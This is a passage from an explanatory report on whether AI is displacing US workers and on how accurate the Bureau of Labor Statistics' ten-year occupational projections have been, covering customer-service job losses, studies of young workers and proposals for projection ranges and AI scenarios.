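The US labour market as a whole shows no sign of mass job loss. Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026 and 4.0% in November, although payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month. If AI is already displacing workers, the effect should appear first in particular occupations and age groups.

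In November 2024, the BLS named 18 occupations that it reasonably expected AI to affect. Their combined employment, about 10 million, fell 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose 0.8%, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*. Without medical secretaries and assistants, whose numbers are growing with healthcare, the group shrank by 1.6%, after also shrinking the year before.

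The result depends heavily on whether customer service representatives are included. Their employment fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, while all 18 occupations together lost only about 20,000 jobs. Employment in the other 17 rose by roughly 1.5%. The figures are better evidence of job losses in customer service, and of smaller losses among secretaries and some sales staff, than of a general decline in jobs exposed to AI.

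The BLS expects the number of customer service jobs to fall by 141,800 between 2025 and 2035, but it fell by nearly that many in the single year before that period. The comparison is rough, because the BLS advises against reading trends from the survey behind the one-year figure, and employers may also have moved call centres abroad or cut staff for other reasons. But if losses continue at close to that pace, they will far exceed the ten-year projection within a few years.

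The best-known evidence on young workers is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell 13% relative to other workers after generative AI came into wide use, while older workers in the same occupations saw little effect. One would expect this pattern if employers used AI instead of hiring beginners, and it is the closest match in the data to Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs. Karger and colleagues summarise the paper together with the studies that question it.

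Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted generative AI. This is the most serious challenge to the Stanford interpretation, because if AI reduces the need for beginners, the decline should be larger at firms that use it. Something else, such as weaker demand, may have reduced hiring in the same occupations. Davis found that employment in sectors highly exposed to AI has lagged since late 2022 but that wages there haven't fallen. The wage finding is harder to interpret, because the average wage rises when firms stop hiring low-paid beginners, even if nobody gets a raise.

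Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab found in 2025 that the mix of occupations in the economy, grouped by AI exposure, had stayed broadly stable. This is compatible with the Stanford result. People aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the workforce, so employers could hire far fewer of them in some occupations without changing the overall mix much.

According to Lichtenberg, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often use Claude to automate than among other workers. McCrory attributes this to AI's uneven abilities, saying that Claude doesn't handle all the tasks of any occupation and that complex work still needs people to direct it and catch its errors. The finding is evidence against the idea that AI is already replacing experienced staff on a large scale. It is weaker evidence about graduates.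 Official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so those who have never had a job aren't counted under any occupation.

The small effects so far may also reflect slow adoption. Anthropic researchers found that companies use AI for only a fraction of what it can do, as Angelo (2026) reports in *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace*. Larger effects could follow if adoption catches up.

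### Which predictions can already be checked

Only the earliest date in Amodei's 2025 prediction, May 2026, has passed. Unemployment was well below 10% that month, but the prediction runs until May 2030. Even then, the claim about entry-level jobs will be harder to judge, because Amodei didn't define which jobs count.

The next deadlines are in 2027. Suleyman's is between February and August, though testing his prediction would require measuring what AI can do in offices, not employment. McCrory expects that AI will not have noticeably raised unemployment by July. The Anthropic scenarios and the first set of forecasts by Karger and colleagues are for 2030. Altman's remark about whole classes of jobs and Amodei's June 2026 warning set no deadline, so no employment figure can prove them wrong.

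## The case for a gradual baseline, and the projections' record

Economists who defend a gradual baseline can accept that AI will do a lot of office work. Their argument is about the delay between a machine being able to do a task and employers needing fewer people. If that delay is long enough, a ten-year projection that assumes the usual pace of change can be roughly right even for a technology that eventually transforms the economy.

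In its August 2026 technical note, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) itself argues that the changes technology brings to occupations "tend to be gradual, not sudden". In its fact sheet on AI, the BLS adds that its assumption of a historical pace of change "has generally proven strong".

### Why technology might change jobs slowly

Most jobs consist of several tasks, so automating one rarely removes the need for the worker. Machovec and colleagues give the example of lawyers. A language model can search case files and draft a brief, but a lawyer still has to check the draft, and clients may prefer advice from a person. In its 2023–33 projections, the BLS therefore expected employment to grow 5.2% for lawyers and 1.2% for paralegals, whose work it expected AI to affect more.

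Michael Handel tested the wider claim in *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation* (2022), an article for the BLS. He took the occupations that writers on automation most often cite as vulnerable and compared their growth in 1999–2009, in 2008–18 and, as projected by the BLS, in 2019–29. He found little sign that these occupations had begun to shrink faster, as they should have if robots and AI were displacing people faster than older computers had.

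Handel suggests that firms often give workers new tasks when software takes over old ones, and that when they do cut jobs, they may wait for people to leave. A single job title can also cover different kinds of work. Some estimates of the threat from self-driving trucks included three million drivers and sales workers, although only 1.7 million drove heavy trucks, and some of those drove cement mixers locally.

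The study predates ChatGPT, so it is evidence about robots and earlier AI. Part of it is also circular, because its figures for 2019–29 are the BLS's own projections, which already assume a gradual pace.

The other part of the defence is that automation can raise demand enough to offset the jobs it removes. In Handel's example, partly automated warehouses lower retail prices, people order more online, and the total number of warehouse workers grows even though each warehouse needs fewer. Handel adds that once online shopping stops growing, nothing offsets the job losses from further automation. US manufacturing reached that point long ago. Its employment fell from 19.5 million in 1979 to 12.6 million in March 2026 because consumption did not grow fast enough to offset automation and foreign competition, according to GlobeSt's *Why AI Won't Automatically Trigger a White Collar Job Collapse*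 (2026). Although large, the loss averages less than 1% a year, so manufacturing is still a fairly good example of gradual change, even though it is a counterexample to the argument about demand.

Earlier alarms about automation also ran ahead of events. In the 1950s and 1960s, fear of computers led to congressional hearings and a presidential commission, and the issue faded when unemployment fell to 3.5%. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation within a decade or two. By the end of 2021, employment of insurance underwriters, whom they had rated among the most vulnerable, had grown 16.4%, while employment of recreational therapists, the safest occupation on their list, had fallen 8.9%, according to ITIF's *Oops* (2022). (ITIF, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is a think tank that is generally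 optimistic about technology.)

The defenders disagree about how much this history proves. ITIF's *An AI Job Apocalypse?* (2025) goes furthest, arguing that technological disruption "has no real bearing on total employment" because, outside recessions, the number of jobs always equals the number of workers. This treats the BLS's full-employment assumption as a law of economics. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) also thinks AI is unlikely to threaten employment directly, but it argues that workers will share in the gains only if they have more bargaining power.

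Academic economists tend to be more guarded. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe a race in which automation displaces people from some tasks while new tasks create work for them, according to Quartz (2026). The best-known case is farming, which employed 41% of American workers in 1900, 16% in 1945 and 2% in 2000. The creation of new tasks explains how the economy absorbed those workers, but new tasks will not necessarily always appear as fast as old ones disappear. In *The labor market impacts of technological change*, Autor (2022) writes that economists' traditional optimism "has eroded" as their understanding has improved, and calls the present an era of uncertainty about AI. Martha Gimbel at Yale has found that the mix of occupations has stayed broadly stable so far, which is compatible with any of these views.

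Much of the disagreement with AI forecasters is about what follows the first wave of disruption. In Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*, the question is whether AI will settle into assisting people, as past technologies did, or keep advancing until it can do essentially all valuable work. Slow adoption delays the second outcome without preventing it, but a ten-year delay would be enough to put it outside a projection that ends in 2035.

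### Photographic process workers

Both sides cite the decline in jobs developing film and making prints, which the BLS foresaw but badly underestimated. It expected about 20,000 of the 86,300 jobs to disappear between 2004 and 2014, but more than 57,000 did. Machovec and colleagues report that only 9,200 were left by 2023.

Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* quotes Patrick Molgaard, whose evidence for delay is that the occupation took five years to halve after 2010. According to the BLS's figures, the decline had begun six years earlier. From 2004 to 2023, employment fell by an average of 11% a year, a rate that halves an occupation about every six years.

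The case supports Molgaard's point about delay, since one in ten of the jobs still existed 19 years after the peak. As a test of ten-year projections, it favours the critics. Although the decline looks slow to a technologist, two thirds of the jobs disappeared within the period the BLS was projecting, and the BLS foresaw only about a third of the loss. The effect of digital cameras was also unusually easy to foresee, because they improved on an existing product and had a clear path into shops and homes. Machovec and colleagues consider AI harder to assess.

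The BLS was right, however, to ignore predictions that truck driving would soon be automated. From 2014 to 2024, the number of heavy-truck drivers grew by over 15 percentage points more than state agencies had projected on average. If the BLS had reacted strongly to every promising technology, it would have predicted the collapse in film processing but also wrongly discouraged people from driving trucks.

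### How accurate the projections have been

The accuracy of the BLS's projections of total employment depends heavily on booms and slumps, which its method leaves out. The BLS (1999) found that its projections of total job growth had been very accurate in three of the five periods it examined, and that accuracy had not improved since the 1960s. For 2002–12 it projected about 20 million new jobs outside farming, but the economy created about six million, largely because of the Great Recession (Derek Thompson, quoted in Legally Sociable's *Who can predict job growth by sector in the next 10 years* (2013)).

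The latest miss was in the other direction. According to the BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, the agency projected that occupations would grow by an average of 6.5% from 2014 to 2024, but they grew by 12.9%. The BLS attributes the difference to the recoveries after the Great Recession and the pandemic. That 6.4-percentage-point error is larger than the gap of about 5.7 points between the Metaculus forecasters and the BLS for 2035. Even if employment falls by 2035, the total alone will not show that AI was the cause.

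The projections for individual occupations are a better test of what the BLS knows about technology. The BLS reports that it was right 86% of the time about whether an occupational group would grow or decline. That is only slightly better than predicting growth for every group, which would have been right 82% of the time because 18 of the 22 major groups grew.

A stricter test compares the BLS projections with a naive model in which every occupation keeps its 2014 share of jobs. The BLS adds up the absolute gaps between each occupation's projected and actual share. The total across detailed occupations was 19.6 for the BLS and 21.1 for the naive model, so all the research into staffing patterns reduced the error by only 7%. The total counts each misplaced job twice, once where the projection has too many jobs and once where it has too few, so the BLS put about 9.8% of jobs in the wrong occupation,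 compared with 10.6% for the naive model.

The results for office work matter most for AI. The share of jobs in office and administrative support changed by about 2.1 percentage points over the decade, and the BLS anticipated only about 0.6 points of that change. It anticipated much more of the change in factory work, roughly two thirds. Some of the measured change may come from new occupational codes, which the BLS had to match to the old ones.

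In *Estimating Occupational Employment*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland in August 2026, Kyle Fee and Theresa Dunne examined how useful the projections are to someone looking for work in a particular state. They compared projected with actual growth for 647 occupations in 36 states from 2014 to 2024. They tested the BLS's national projections, the states' own projections, and a simple trend that carried forward each occupation's growth from 2009 to 2014.

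| Measure | National (BLS) | State agencies | Simple trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, percentage points | 28.2 | 28.5 | 34.7 |
| Correlation with actual growth | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Direction correct | about 60% | about 60% | about 50% |

An average error of 28.2 points is very large when average growth was 8.3%. A correlation of 0.23 means the national projections account for about 5% of the variation in growth between occupations and states. But the BLS clearly beat the simple trend, which was no better than chance at predicting the direction of change. So the complaint that the BLS merely extrapolates is too strong, because its industry models and research add information that recent trends lack.

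The 86% and 60% figures differ mainly because the BLS compares a national projection with the national outcome, while Fee and Dunne compare it with the outcome in each state. Suppose the BLS projects that an occupation will grow, and it grows nationally but shrinks in 14 of the 36 states. The BLS would count one correct projection out of one, while Fee and Dunne would count 22 out of 36, or 61%. Survey estimates for a small occupation in one state are also noisier than national ones.

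The two evaluations also treat changes in occupational codes differently. Fee and Dunne kept only occupations whose codes were consistent. The BLS did much the same in its 2012–22 evaluation, but for 2014–24 it converted the old codes to the new ones to include every occupation, sometimes by combining several into one, according to the BLS's *Methods of Projections Evaluation*. The Cleveland Fed attributes the increase to 86% from previous evaluations to this change. The higher figure is not evidence that the BLS has become better at projecting.

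Maxim Massenkoff, an economist at Anthropic, judged the *Occupational Outlook Handbook* more favourably in *How predictable is job destruction?* (2025). The Handbook predicted the direction of change correctly roughly 70% of the time, according to The Indicator from Planet Money's *Which jobs are future-proofed?* (2026). Over two decades, the third of occupations with the best projected growth grew 57%, and the third with the worst grew 12%. This ranking is probably more useful than an accurate total to a student choosing between careers.

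### Whether the BLS underestimates change

The BLS has made some very large errors about particular occupations. *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* (Atalay 2020) points out that in 2010 the BLS projected 7% growth in the number of telemarketers over the decade, but the number fell by almost half. Heppner cites data scientists, whose number grew 553% when the BLS had projected 23%, although some of that growth may reflect changes in job titles. Heppner estimates that the BLS understates the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three.

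Much of that shortfall would appear even if the BLS had no bias. Suppose five of ten occupations will grow 25% and the other five will shrink 15%, but forecasters can't tell which will grow. The best single projection for each is 5% growth, so the projections show no change in the mix of jobs.

Atalay's results suggest that this explains most of Heppner's finding. Across 100 groups of occupations, the BLS projections accounted for 25.6% of the variation in how fast each group's share of jobs grew from 2010 to 2019. Where the BLS projected a ten-point difference in growth between two groups, the actual difference averaged about 11 points, so the projected differences were about the right size on average. Projections like these vary only about half as much as the outcomes, which is close to the lower end of Heppner's range. The understatement is therefore mainly a reason to publish ranges,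 since making every projection more extreme would not fix it.

Atalay found one systematic weakness, which concerned automation. Adding Frey and Osborne's automation scores raised the share of variation explained from 25.6% to 33.9%. A group they rated certain to be automated grew about 16 points less than one with the same BLS projection that they rated completely safe. Frey and Osborne's 47% figure was a poor guide to how many jobs would disappear, but their ranking contained information about the 2010s that the BLS had missed.

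### What the record can show about AI

Technology advanced at something like its historical pace in every decade these evaluations cover. The record can therefore show how well the BLS projects when that pace continues, as it assumes, but not whether the pace will continue. The recent decades were also unusually calm. David Deming and Lawrence Summers measured more than a century of change in the mix of US occupations and found a stretch of stability from 1990 to 2017, as the Harvard Gazette's *Is AI already shaking up labor market?* (2025) reports. They see early signs that AI is ending that stability.

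A naive model, which assumes no change in the mix of jobs, does well in a calm period. If change speeds up, it will do worse, and the BLS could beat it by a wider margin even as the BLS's own errors grow. The evidence on delays in adopting technology may apply better to a period of faster change, because it comes from how organisations behave. But past delays partly reflect the time needed to install machines and retrain staff, and AI agents that can use existing software may shorten both.

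### Ranges, scenarios and faster updates

The easiest remedy is to publish a range for each occupation, as Heppner proposes. The BLS could calculate it from its past errors without any data on AI. The ranges would be wide: in the Cleveland Fed's sample, the national projections averaged growth of about 5%, and a range extending by the average error in each direction would run from −23% to +33%. They would still reflect only the errors of past decades, so they would not account for an unprecedented technology.

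More frequent updates would help less. The BLS already revises its projections every year and says this is how it deals with uncertainty about AI. Those annual revisions nearly halved projected growth for computer occupations within two editions. A monthly edition would include new evidence sooner but keep the same assumption about the pace of technology, and the BLS's main survey of occupations is annual anyway.

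The more ambitious proposal is an alternative scenario in which AI advances quickly. The BLS replies that any adjustments would be "highly speculative" without data on how productivity gains would differ between industries.

There is good evidence for the BLS's caution. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Revisiting the past, present and future of work*, Oxford researchers re-ran well-known automation studies using the same expert opinions but different statistical models, and their estimates of the share of workers at risk varied widely. Newer scores of AI exposure have not predicted employment any better. Gad Levanon of the Burning Glass Institute compared two leading sets of scores with employment data up to 2025 and found that, on one of them, more exposed occupations had grown slightly faster. Clerical and sales jobs fell sharply, while much professional work, which both sets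 rate as highly exposed, grew faster than before. If the BLS had used those scores to lower its projections, it would have lowered them for many of the wrong occupations.

This is a strong reason not to change the main projection, but it doesn't rule out a labelled scenario. Adjusting the main projection requires evidence about what AI will do, while a scenario requires only a clearly stated assumption. The BLS already calls its main projection "a potential scenario" and assumes full employment in 2035 without claiming to know that the economy will reach it.

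The invented economy from earlier, with 60 million workers in services, 36 million in manufacturing and 4 million between jobs, shows what a scenario could add. Suppose AI raises output per worker in services to 16% above the baseline and changes nothing in manufacturing.

- If customers buy 16% more services, service firms still need 60 million workers.
- If customers buy only 8% more, service firms need about 55.9 million. Under the full-employment assumption, the other 4.1 million work in manufacturing.
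- If the BLS dropped that assumption and none of the 4.1 million found work, unemployment would double to about 8%.

The comparison shows that demand matters as much as productivity, whichever case is true. But a scenario with faster productivity growth would not address the critics' objections unless the BLS also relaxed its full-employment assumption.

One remaining objection is that readers might mistake an official scenario for an official forecast, as some commentators already do with the main projection. The other, more serious objection is that the BLS itself warns that its methods are unsuited to very rapid change. The agency could credibly model productivity growth somewhat above the historical rate, but for transformative AI it would need a different model or would have to keep leaving such estimates to others.
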